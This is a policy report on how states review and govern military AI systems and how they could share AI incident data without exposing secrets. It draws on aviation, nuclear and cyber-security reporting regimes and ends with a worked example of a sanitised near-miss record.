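Engineers can reduce the risk that a weapon hits a bus, but they do not decide whether the weapon is lawful. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so it covers imports as well as domestically made systems.

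A lawyer reviewing the drone would ask whether commanders could use it in the expected conditions and still distinguish soldiers from civilians. The lawyer can't determine that from the manual and needs test results for those conditions, with new results when the software or the surroundings change.

The treaty lets each state decide how to review weapons and does not require anyone to publish the outcome. It also does not settle whether software that only proposes targets is a "means or method of warfare". China and Russia are parties. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own rules. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI also calls on its endorsers to use legal reviews.

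Directive 3000.09 requires a policy review by senior officials as well as a legal review, but the policy review has wide exceptions. It does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, or to supervised systems that defend staffed bases or crewed vessels against sudden or massed attacks by engaging objects such as incoming missiles. Patriot in automatic mode would probably fall under the second exception, despite its record of friendly fire. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

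The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. That excludes an unarmed surveillance drone that strays over a border and, apparently, most decision-support software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. If the Pentagon accepted that, Maven would be hard to exclude. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues instead for tightening the existing terms, which people routinely confuse.

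Either change could come soon. As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that, so it is worth checking whether the 2023 text has been replaced before relying on it.

For weapons that use AI, the review also requires officials to check for consistency with the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan, which the department has not finished implementing. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that congressional auditors found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts for the work, and its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials can still mark the check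 as complete, but some of the guidance it depends on may not exist yet.

In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. Congress has since addressed these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The section covers notification of the waivers and adds provisions on legal reviews.

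The directive's definitions may be its most useful part for states trying to agree on what counts as an incident. "Failure" includes human error, jamming, cyberattack and unexpected battlefield situations as well as broken software. An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. That definition would be hard to apply to the Minab school, which the missile apparently hit as intended. Negotiators who borrowed it would have to decide whether an accurate hit on a wrongly identified building counts.

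### How NATO standardisation agreements work

NATO uses standardisation agreements, known as STANAGs, in which allies agree to apply a common standard. It cannot order its members to follow a standard the way the Pentagon can order its own staff to follow a directive. The agreement records the allies' commitment, and the technical content is usually in a separate allied publication.

A group of national experts drafts the text, and each ally then states whether it will ratify the text, fully or with reservations, or stay out. Once enough allies have ratified it, the NATO Standardization Office issues the agreement. Each ally's practice changes only when its government puts the agreement into its own orders, manuals or contracts. Two allies may therefore ratify the same agreement while only one follows it, or they may follow different parts. NATO also issues standardisation recommendations,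 which allies can use without ratifying anything.

Allies have used STANAGs for many subjects, including ammunition, radio links, drone controls and the exchange of flight-safety reports. The usual purpose of a STANAG is interoperability, the ability of forces to work together. This also provides some safety, but only if units apply what their governments have agreed. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, for example, had not loaded the coalition's shared identification codes.

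AOP-52, a NATO publication on the safety of computing systems in munitions, is also a precedent. The American standard MIL-STD-882E refers readers to it for advice on analysing software. A similar publication for AI could set common test conditions or a common format for reporting failures, and allies could adopt it without revealing the results for any particular weapon. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a responsible-AI certification standard in February 2023. Such a standard would apply to companies mainly through contracts, as MIL-STD-882E does.

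STANAGs are less useful for relations with rivals. Russia or China could read the unclassified ones, and might learn from them how allied drones identify themselves, but neither country helps write them. Both would be reluctant to adopt a NATO standard and would find an ISO document easier to accept.

### What civilian standards require

ISO/IEC 42001, first published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. Leaders must set a policy and assign responsibilities. Staff must assess risks, consider the effects on individuals and society, choose controls and justify any they leave out. The standard's controls include a plan for telling users about incidents. The organisation must then audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An independent auditor can certify the management system, but the standard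 sets no maximum error rate, so a company that meets it could still sell an inaccurate classifier.

ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, is guidance on managing AI risk, and organisations can't be certified against it. It applies ISO's general risk management method to AI: establish the context, identify and analyse risks, decide what to do about them, and keep monitoring. It also lists sources of risk specific to AI, which a defence ministry could use to help identify hazards under MIL-STD-882E, since that standard has no comparable guidance on machine learning.

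NIST issued version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for revisions. The framework is voluntary and has four functions. "Govern" sets up responsibility, "map" establishes what a system is for and whom it could affect, "measure" tests it, and "manage" deals with the risks. Under "manage", organisations should track incidents and errors and tell those concerned, including affected communities, although armies are unlikely to tell people who live near a possible target.

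Civilian and military settings differ in their assumptions about enemies as well as secrecy. NIST does consider attackers who corrupt data or trick a model. But a company can usually take a system offline while it repairs the damage, whereas a unit under fire may have nothing else to use. None of the three documents deals with the lawful use of force. An impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 covers harm to people in general, but a weapon is meant to harm some people, so its assessors need the law of war to determine whom it may lawfully harm.

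The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has addressed military needs more directly. In 2024 a research group in its standards association published a framework on human decision-making over the life of AI systems in defence, which sets out decisions and questions for the people responsible at each stage. The framework is a discussion document, so nobody can certify compliance with it. IEEE 7009, published the same year, is a full standard on fail-safe design for autonomous systems. Such design is important because what a drone does after losing its link can determine whether a fault becomes an incident.

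Engineers already combine military and civilian standards. MIL-STD-882 provides little detail on which precautions suit which level of risk, and *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) draws that detail from a safety standard for cars. The car standard is useful here because brakes and steering fail in much the same way on an army truck as on a car. It would help less with target recognition, which has no close civilian equivalent.

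### Military exclusions and dual-use suppliers

Civilian law could turn some of these voluntary practices into duties, but the main AI laws do not cover defence. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private company. This exclusion would not change under the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start in August 2026.

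The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, also excludes matters of national defence. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security either, though these must still respect international law, including human rights. Governments had practical reasons for the exclusions, since defence is largely a national responsibility in Europe and the law of war already governs military operations. But that law has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on technical files, data quality or reporting.

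The word "exclusively" matters most to dual-use suppliers, companies that sell to both civilian and military customers. Suppose a firm sells image-recognition software to border police and to an army. If it markets one product to both, the Act applies to that product. If it makes a separate version for the army alone, the Act does not apply to that version. A civilian product also falls outside the Act once an army takes it over for purely military use. If the police later use a military system, that system has to comply.

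Some civilian duties will carry over to military systems in practice, because a firm with one team, one set of training data and one testing routine is unlikely to set up worse ones for the army. The legal duty to report incidents does not carry over. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days, so regulators should hear of a defect that causes harm in the police version of a system. If the same defect appears first in the army's version, the Act does not require anyone to tell regulators, and the police may go on using the software.

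A defence ministry can close that gap by contract. It could require ISO/IEC 42001 certification, documentation like that required by the AI Act, or notice of defects found in civilian use. Contracts can also remove restrictions. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic after it rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A supplier can therefore keep its civilian commitments in defence work only to the extent that the customer allows it or the supplier can afford to lose the customer.

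### Would common standards build confidence?

The first argument for common standards is that governments that use "failure" or "near miss" in the same sense can exchange a short message without arguing over terms. Common standards also let engineers from different countries compare methods without discussing particular weapons. When the rules are published, outsiders can learn what a state requires of its own weapons. Anyone in Beijing or Moscow can read in Directive 3000.09 that American policy requires an autonomous weapon to break off an attack, or ask its operator, when it cannot complete the attack within set limits.

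However, a certificate for a process does not show an outsider how a system behaves. A foreign government cannot tell from Directive 3000.09 whether a given drone passed its review, had a waiver or did not need a review. When reporters asked about particular weapons, a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on any of them, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

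The objection applies especially to MIL-STD-882E. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that under this standard a designated authority decides what risk is acceptable, without reference to wider social or industry norms. That makes sense in war, when a commander may need an imperfect weapon at once. But two countries could follow the standard and accept very different levels of risk, so a rival's adoption of it would be only mildly reassuring.

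The objection applies to certificates, but not to every use of standards. Allies can also show each other test results, and they need a common format to interpret them. Between rivals, the most promising standards cover behaviour that outsiders can observe. If a government announces that its unarmed drones turn back after losing contact, its neighbour can check this on radar without seeing the hazard log.

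## How do existing incident-reporting systems get people and states to report?

People report their own mistakes more readily when nobody can use the report to punish them. Governments report accidents more readily when the duty to report is narrow and they get something in return, such as a place in the investigation. Civil aviation, military aviation, nuclear power and cyber security all have working systems based on such arrangements. Good evidence shows that these arrangements produce reports, but the evidence on how much harm they prevent is much weaker.

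### Civil aviation

Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains, sets the rules for investigating civil aircraft accidents. The country where an airliner crashes must notify the countries that registered, designed and built it, as well as the operator's country, and then investigate or delegate the investigation. According to the US Naval Safety Command's *Safety Investigations with Foreign Partners*, the notified countries may send representatives but have no explicit right to a separate inquiry, and no higher body settles disagreements.

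ICAO expects the investigating country to produce a preliminary report within 30 days, which it may keep confidential, and a public final report within 12 months if possible. If the final report is late, investigators must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. The other countries see a confidential draft and have 60 days to comment, as the AIN trade-press article *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023) explains. The investigators must amend the report or attach the comments, so a government that disputes the findings can at least get its objection on the record.

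The investigation's only purpose is to prevent another accident, not to apportion blame or liability. Investigators may not release cockpit recordings, witness statements or their own analysis for other purposes unless a national authority decides that the benefit of release outweighs the harm to future investigations. This gives a pilot who talks to an accident investigator some protection, but not immunity, because police and courts can still run their own cases.

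The Chicago Convention does not cover military aircraft, so its Annex 13 applies to armed forces mainly when they hit a civilian aircraft. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner after mistaking it for a threat, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied responsibility for three days. It then led the investigation into its own armed forces' act, because the aircraft had crashed in Iran. Its final report, published under Annex 13, blamed a misaligned air-defence unit and errors by the operator, but Canada and Ukraine rejected it as inadequate.

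The United States set up a separate system for events that fall short of an accident. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and flew into a mountain near Washington. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 to give airlines a way to share such warnings.

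The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for ASRS, but NASA collects the reports. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA asked NASA to do this because it recognised that its own power to suspend pilots' licences would put people off reporting. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators can all file reports. Those who do so within ten days of breaking a rule can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds that they broke it. They lose this protection if they acted deliberately, if the event was a crime or an accident, or if the FAA has found that they committed another violation in the previous five years.

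A NASA analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter. If the report points to a serious hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. NASA also publishes a selection of reports in a public database. By April 2026, it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. The offer of limited immunity probably also skews the collection towards errors that reporters think somebody else has noticed.

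### Military aviation

Armed forces deal with the conflict between encouraging candour and enforcing discipline by investigating twice. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011, amended 2019) requires a safety investigation solely to prevent future mishaps. A separate legal investigation follows the most serious accidents and all friendly-fire incidents, and gathers evidence for lawsuits, disciplinary action and public release. Nobody may serve on both. The safety investigators share physical evidence and facts with the legal investigators, but withhold their own analysis and anything a witness told them in confidence.

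A safety investigator must promise confidentiality explicitly, record the promise and offer it only to witnesses who might otherwise hold back. The promise does not cover the same account if the witness repeats it to legal investigators. Nobody may use a protected statement to discipline people or decide who is liable. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) makes misuse an offence under military law and bars commanders from using a safety report to decide whether to open a legal investigation. In 1984 the US Supreme Court confirmed that such statements are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, according to The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege*. The UK government's *Regulatory Article 1420* sets a milder rule, under which inquiry panels should avoid "the explicit attribution of blame".

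Secrecy also hinders learning inside the force. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that US Air Force mechanics used to wait months for the lessons of an accident, because most had not signed the agreements needed to see the safety findings. They had to rely on the public version, which leaves out some relevant information.

The American instruction requires units to report friendly fire within 48 hours and other serious accidents within 45 days. The friendly-fire reports are supposed to go to US Joint Forces Command, which the Pentagon closed in August 2011, two months after it issued the instruction. The 2019 amendment did not change the recipient. Near misses do not count as "mishaps", so each service decides how to handle them. A drone that strayed over a border and landed intact would count as a near miss.

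Two NATO standardisation agreements extend the exchange to allies. STANAG 3101, formerly *Exchange of Accident/Incident Information Concerning Aircraft and Missiles* (1993), was retitled *Exchange of Flight Safety Information* (2016) and also covers drones and lists of national contacts. STANAG 3531, titled *Safety Investigation and Reporting of Accidents/Incidents Involving Military Aircraft and/or Missiles* (1991) in an earlier edition, governs accidents that involve two or more nations. The latest listed editions, AFSP-1.1 and AFSP-1.3, date from 2021 and are restricted, so outsiders cannot read the current terms.

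The US Department of the Army's regulation *Investigation of NATO Nation Aircraft or Missile Accidents and Incidents* (1980) gives some idea of how STANAG 3531 works. Under the regulation, the allies involved normally form one committee, and if they cannot agree on the cause, the report sets out each national view. An ally that declines to take part may not see the result. According to the regulation, some allies treat safety reports as privileged, while others allow courts and disciplinary bodies to use them. American investigators still may not promise confidentiality in a joint inquiry if the other countries would not protect the American part of the report.

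Host countries do not always follow STANAG 3531 after a crash. When an American MV-22B aircraft crashed in Norway in March 2022, the Norwegian investigators called the agreement a suggestion and at first kept the Americans away from the wreck and the flight recorder. They also accidentally recorded over some of the crew's video. After a crash in Nepal in 2015, however, the Nepalese armed forces followed the agreement without dispute, although Nepal is not in NATO. These accounts come from Naval Safety Command, which was a party to the disputes. It recommends agreeing on the procedure with the host country before an exercise starts.

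### Nuclear accidents

Two days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout, before the Soviet government had announced the accident. That September, governments adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which took effect in October. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations.

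A state that has a nuclear accident must "forthwith" notify the countries the accident may affect and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which passes the message on. The message gives the nature, time and, where appropriate, place of the accident. The state must promptly follow with whatever data it has on the release, the weather and protective measures, and the cause it gives can be an assumed one. It must then send updates and, where practicable, answer questions from affected countries. Each party names a point of contact available at all times. Recipients may use the data freely unless the sender provides it in confidence.

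The duty applies only if a release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's radiological safety. The state that had the accident makes that judgement. When it signed, Italy complained that the duty should cover every accident. There is no inspection and no penalty, and the United States, the Soviet Union, China and France all opted out of compulsory arbitration.

The convention apparently covers military reactors, since it applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located", but its list of facilities and activities leaves out nuclear weapons. India said it was disappointed by this omission, according to the declarations collected in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. To meet such objections, the five recognised nuclear powers pledged to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported.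 Britain stated that it "would in practice notify" others of accidents to military equipment, and China confirmed its own pledge in writing that November. The convention allows such voluntary notices, so governments that would not accept a duty to report weapons accidents could still promise to report them.

The record of reporting since then is mixed. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source. In August 2019 an explosion during a Russian military test near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed several nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Several Russian stations in the network that monitors nuclear tests then stopped sending data. A Russian official said the accident was no business of the organisation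 running the network. Other countries saw no dangerous fallout, so Russia could argue that the accident had not reached the convention's threshold for reporting.

Countries share less urgent lessons from nuclear power plants through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA runs with the Nuclear Energy Agency. National coordinators submit analyses of unusual events, including the causes and what the operator changed. Only participating countries can read the reports, because the organisers want candid accounts. Governments send urgent warnings through a separate IAEA website for official contact points, so they do not have to wait for engineers to finish an analysis.

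### Software vulnerabilities

In cyber security, the person who finds a flaw often has no connection to the organisation responsible for it. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, or to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The maker confirms the flaw and prepares a fix, and then they publish the details so that customers know to install the fix. The Carnegie Mellon centre normally publishes after 45 days, and Google's Project Zero sets a 90-day deadline. Publication goes ahead even if the maker has done nothing, which gives the finder some leverage.

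People who find security flaws have reason to fear prosecution, because probing a computer system without permission is often a crime. Many organisations therefore promise not to take legal action against people who follow their rules. The Pentagon has done so since 2016 and had received more than 50,000 reports by 2024. Its programme covers publicly accessible systems, not weapons, but it shows that a military can accept reports of flaws from outsiders if its lawyers agree the terms in advance.

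National response teams, which help defend a country's networks, exchange warnings directly and through a global forum called FIRST. They label messages by colour to show who may see them. "Red" information is for the named recipients only, and "clear" information can go to anyone. A team that shares a message more widely than its label allows risks getting no more messages, but usually faces no legal sanction. Governments can also contact each other through a UN directory of cyber contacts.

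Some governments have made reporting compulsory. From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require manufacturers to report, within 24 hours, any flaw that attackers are already exploiting. The act exempts products made exclusively for defence. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that this rule had probably helped Chinese hacking groups obtain unpatched flaws. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own operations, after an internal review. Governments that both defend and attack networks are awkward recipients for such reports, because they may gain more from using a flaw than from having it fixed.

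### Does reporting rise, and does harm fall?

Denmark provides the clearest evidence on incentives. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, promised confidentiality and ruled out punishment for most honest mistakes. Reports to the air traffic service rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. Recorded cases of aircraft coming too close also rose, from about 15 to between 40 and 50, most likely because controllers had previously not reported some of them. Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

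A fall in reports is hard to interpret. When an American programme for business aviation recorded fewer violations during 2025, its organiser, the Air Charter Safety Foundation, suggested that safety might have improved or that fewer people might be taking part (AIN, 2025). NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. The foundation concluded in 2026 that its data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed (ACSF, 2026).

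Accident figures also do not show whether reporting systems make flying safer. AIN (2026) reports that airliner accidents worldwide fell from 140 in 2024 to 101 in 2025, while deaths among passengers and crew rose sharply to 420. A single Air India crash accounted for more than half of those deaths. Flying has become far safer over longer periods, but reporting systems were introduced alongside better engines, radar and training. After the TWA crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Any later fall in such crashes might be due to ASRS, the devices or both.

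The evidence is better for particular changes. NASA says ASRS reports considerably influenced the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, but concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

Cyber researchers can test some effects more directly, because they have dated records of thousands of software flaws. Economists led by Ashish Arora found in 2010 that publishing a flaw made the software's maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. In an earlier study, Arora and two colleagues found that releasing a fix for a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then declined. Presumably the fix showed attackers where to look before every user had installed it. An army that told its allies about a weakness in its drones would face the same danger until it had updated the whole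 fleet.

### What would transfer to armed forces

**Separating safety from discipline** is the easiest feature to transfer, since many armed forces already do it for aircraft. The American rules allow promises of confidentiality after friendly fire and in accidents involving "complex systems", which could include AI. But they mainly protect what people tell investigators, and an AI system's logs may already show what the operator saw, how long they looked and what they approved. The rules don't treat unanalysed flight-recorder data as privileged, and they would probably treat AI logs the same way. An operator who knows that lawyers will read the log gains less from a confidential interview.

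The separation is also weakest in cases like the Minab school strike. If safety investigators discover criminal conduct that helped cause an accident, they must suspend their work and notify the criminal authorities. This is right, because safety privilege should not hide a war crime, but it gives witnesses to the worst incidents the most reason to stay silent. Armed forces would probably learn more from near misses, where nobody has died and the legal stakes are lower. They could encourage those reports by offering immunity, similar to that under ASRS, to people who promptly report unintentional errors.

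**A receiver with no power to punish** is harder to arrange. NASA works as a receiver of pilots' reports because it neither licenses pilots nor employs most of them. A military safety centre can be outside the reporter's chain of command, but it still belongs to the same force, and a civilian body would need access to secrets. Arranging this between states is harder still, as the Chinese rule on software flaws suggests.

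**Removing identifying details** protects a pilot whose flight is one of thousands like it, but a new AI system may be in service with only two units. Anyone in the force could then work out who reported a fault, and a foreign analyst could perhaps work out where the system was. The American rules require removing dates, places and serial numbers, but state that some events are too well known for this to work, so reports of those events have to stay privileged. Combining reports over several years would do more for commanders who fear exposure, but it would delay the lessons.

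A short first message transfers better to military AI because it reveals little. Like a nuclear accident notice, it can leave the cause for later and so avoid admitting legal fault, which should reassure lawyers. The incentive to send it is less certain. Governments know that fallout will set off their neighbours' detectors, so they may not be able to keep a nuclear accident secret for long. Neighbours can also see a drone cross their border, but they cannot see a decision-support system nearly recommend the wrong target. States will probably notify others of the visible failures first, and the convention's history suggests that they will prefer voluntary pledges to a duty that covers their weapons.

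**Reciprocity** gives commanders a reason to accept some exposure. The Department of Defense permits the exchange of privileged safety findings only with allied or partner forces that protect them and provide similar information in return. The findings must concern similar aircraft or systems, and nobody may pass on confidential witness statements. If a partner fails to protect the information, the exchange stops until the partner fixes the problem. Allies that fly the same drone with the same software could adopt these terms almost unchanged, but rivals would have much less information to exchange.

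The **publication deadline** used in cyber security is the feature least suited to armed forces. It works because an outsider has found the fault and can publish it whether or not the maker agrees. Few outsiders can test a military AI system, and those who can, such as suppliers and allied engineers, usually work under secrecy rules. A supplier might find the same defect in products it has sold to several countries, but it could warn the other customers only if its contracts allowed it.

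## How could states share incident data without giving away secrets?

A state can often share what it learned from an incident without sharing the underlying data. To avoid the same failure, another navy needs to know what kind of system failed, in what conditions, and what to test. It seldom needs the exact positions, sensor ranges, software versions and fleet sizes that navies most want to keep secret.

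### Four kinds of information

The table ranks the kinds of information a state might share by how much each would help others improve safety. The ranking is a judgement, and it would change for two forces that run identical software.

| What a state might share | Safety value to others | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Causal findings | High: engineers can look for the same fault | A particular weakness, perhaps one that still exists |
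| Raw sensor data and logs | High for forces with the same system, low for the rest | Sensor quality, tactics, positions and operators' actions |
| Warnings about a class of failure | Moderate, but useful to anyone with a similar type of system | Little, except that something went wrong |
| Investigation procedures | Indirect: they help others judge later findings | Almost nothing |

Raw data gives away the most secrets and is only the second most useful thing to share, after findings about the cause. A minute of drone video shows how sharp the camera is and how the drone approaches a target, and an enemy could use it to test decoys. Engineers who don't have the same software would learn little from it. A finding that the software misreads wooden hulls in low sun, because its training images included few of them, would help those engineers more and expose less. A state could also share only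 a warning to test ship classifiers on wooden hulls in low sun, which any navy could act on without knowing whose vessels had the fault.

Some ministries may have no raw data to share. CIGI's *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper by two UNIDIR researchers, calls for agreements on data exchange within governments and with private companies, partly to keep data from becoming "locked in" with one company. A navy whose supplier keeps the logs would need the supplier's consent before it could investigate an incident properly or tell anyone else about it.

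States can most easily start by sharing procedures, which cover who investigates an incident, how long a force keeps its logs and when it suspends a system. *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026) argues that states can begin with such non-sensitive practices and move to more sensitive ones later. Its proposals include incident-report templates and records good enough to reconstruct what happened.

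### The OECD's reporting framework

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) already provides a civilian template of 29 criteria. These were chosen from 88 candidates in four sources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal on product recalls. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 filled gaps.

Seven fields are mandatory: the title, the description, how the AI relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The rest, including the date, the country and the name of the system, are optional, which suits armed forces well. Others can also adapt the framework to their own setting.

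The OECD paper "Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms" defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to people, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard", which includes near misses. Neither definition covers a foreign government mistaking an accident for an attack, which a military version would have to add.

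A shared incident report would also need to record what people knew and did. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people, after its Aegis combat system identified the airliner as a military aircraft. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) reports that the commander of another American ship nearby had correctly concluded that the aircraft was civilian, but he trusted Aegis more than his own judgement and did not pass on his view. The OECD form has an option for "human error" but no field for doubts that people had and did not share.

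A form is only part of a reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine systems in safety-critical industries and identified seven design choices, including who receives reports, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report is submitted. The OECD framework mostly leaves these choices to whoever adopts it.

### A sanitised record of a near miss

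Suppose an armed, uncrewed vessel is patrolling near a fishing ground at dusk. Its software classifies a wooden fishing boat as a fast attack craft, steers towards it and requests permission to fire. The operator sees nets in the camera picture and refuses. Investigators later find that the training images included few wooden boats in low sun, and that a separate tracking program had overestimated the boat's speed.

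The navy could send the record below to a trusted third party, which would pass it to other member states. Asterisks mark the OECD's mandatory fields. The last seven rows are additions for military use.

| Field | Entry that other states see | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Title* | Uncrewed patrol vessel misidentifies fishing boat | Kept | Gives only the type of system |
| 2. Description* | At dusk, software classed a wooden fishing boat as a fast attack craft and requested permission to fire; the operator refused | Blurred | Distances and speeds would show how far the sensors can see |
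| 3. How the AI relates to the incident* | Direct cause | Kept | Readers need it to judge relevance |
| 4. Submitter* | A member navy | Blurred | Only the third party knows which one |
| 5. Date | Within the past two years | Blurred | Readers could match an exact date to ship-tracking records |
| 6. Country | Blank | Withheld | Would reveal a patrol area |
| 7. Supporting material* | Two-page summary of the investigation | Blurred | Video and logs would show sensor quality |
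| 8. System name and version | Blank | Withheld | Would tell an enemy which vessels have the fault |
| 9. Developer and deployer | Blank | Withheld | The supplier's name could identify the vessel |
| 10. Severity* | Serious hazard | Kept | Nobody came to harm, but people could have died |
| 11. Harm type* | Physical (potential) | Kept | Reveals nothing about the system |
| 12. Quantity of harm | No deaths, injuries or damage | Kept | Helps readers compare cases |
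| 13. Unintended or wrongful use | No | Kept | Rules out misuse as the explanation |
| 14. Affected stakeholders | Fishing crew | Blurred | Their nationality would suggest the location |
| 15. Impact on human rights | None occurred; right to life at risk | Kept | Shows why the near miss was serious |
| 16. AI principles | Safety; robustness | Kept | Lets readers search for similar cases |
| 17. Industry | Defence | Kept | Already clear from the title |
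| 18. Business function | Other: maritime patrol | Kept | The OECD's named options do not include military operations |
| 19. Critical function | National defence and border security | Kept | A standard OECD option |
| 20. Breadth of deployment | Blank | Withheld | Would indicate the size of the fleet |
| 21. Link to training data | Yes: few wooden boats in low sun | Blurred | Image sources and numbers would point to other gaps |
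| 22. Link to the AI model | Yes: high confidence in a wrong answer | Blurred | An enemy could try to stay below the exact alert threshold |
| 23. Usage rights | Blank | Withheld | Licence terms could identify the supplier |
| 24. Interaction of AI systems | Yes: a tracking program overestimated the boat's speed | Kept | Other navies combine similar programs |
| 25. Task | Object detection | Kept | Readers need it to find comparable systems |
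| 26. Maximum autonomy | Medium: steers itself under supervision, but an operator must approve fire | Kept | Reassures neighbours and reveals little |
| 27. Action taken | Crews check the camera first; developers retrained the model | Blurred | The date of the update would show how long the fault lasted |
| 28. Steps to reproduce | Blank | Withheld | Amounts to instructions for triggering the fault |
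| 29. Additional information | The seven rows below | Kept | Holds the military fields |
| Conditions | Dusk, calm sea, wooden hull | Blurred | Exact readings could give away the time and place |
| Weapon status | Armed; did not fire | Kept | Neighbours will ask this first |
| Operator's role | Refused within a minute | Blurred | Exact timing would show how fast crews react |
| Possible misreading by another state | Yes; the navy informed that state | Blurred | The state's name would reveal the location |
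| Tampering | Investigators found no sign of it | Kept | Readers need to separate faults from attacks |
| Confidence in the cause | High: engineers repeated the error in tests | Kept | Tells readers how far to rely on the finding |
| Suggested test | Try ship classifiers on wooden boats in low sun | Kept | Any navy can act on it |

Only six of the 36 fields are blank, and the record contains enough for another navy to check its own vessels. An ally that operates the same vessel would need more, especially the software version and the steps to reproduce the error, which it could receive in a separate annex.

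Blurring a record hides which state wrote it only if several states could have written it. Suppose 12 members operate uncrewed vessels, five of them arm the vessels, and two of those five patrol fishing grounds. A reader who finds all three details in a record can narrow its source to two navies, and one newspaper story could reveal which. Before releasing a record, the third party should count how many members match all the details left in it. If too few do, the third party can remove more detail or withhold the record.

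### Who should receive it

Allies can exchange all four kinds of information under their existing agreements on protecting secrets. But a channel limited to allies leaves out the states most likely to misread an accident. The fishing boat's home country may well be a rival, and the AI on that country's own patrol vessels may have the same gap in its training data.

**Rivals** can share a narrower set of records. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that working with a rival on AI safety could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information or create an opening for sabotage. They judge that verification methods and shared protocols may still be suitable areas for cooperation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025)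 likewise suggests that incident reporting and risk-management protocols may be safer topics than technical cooperation.

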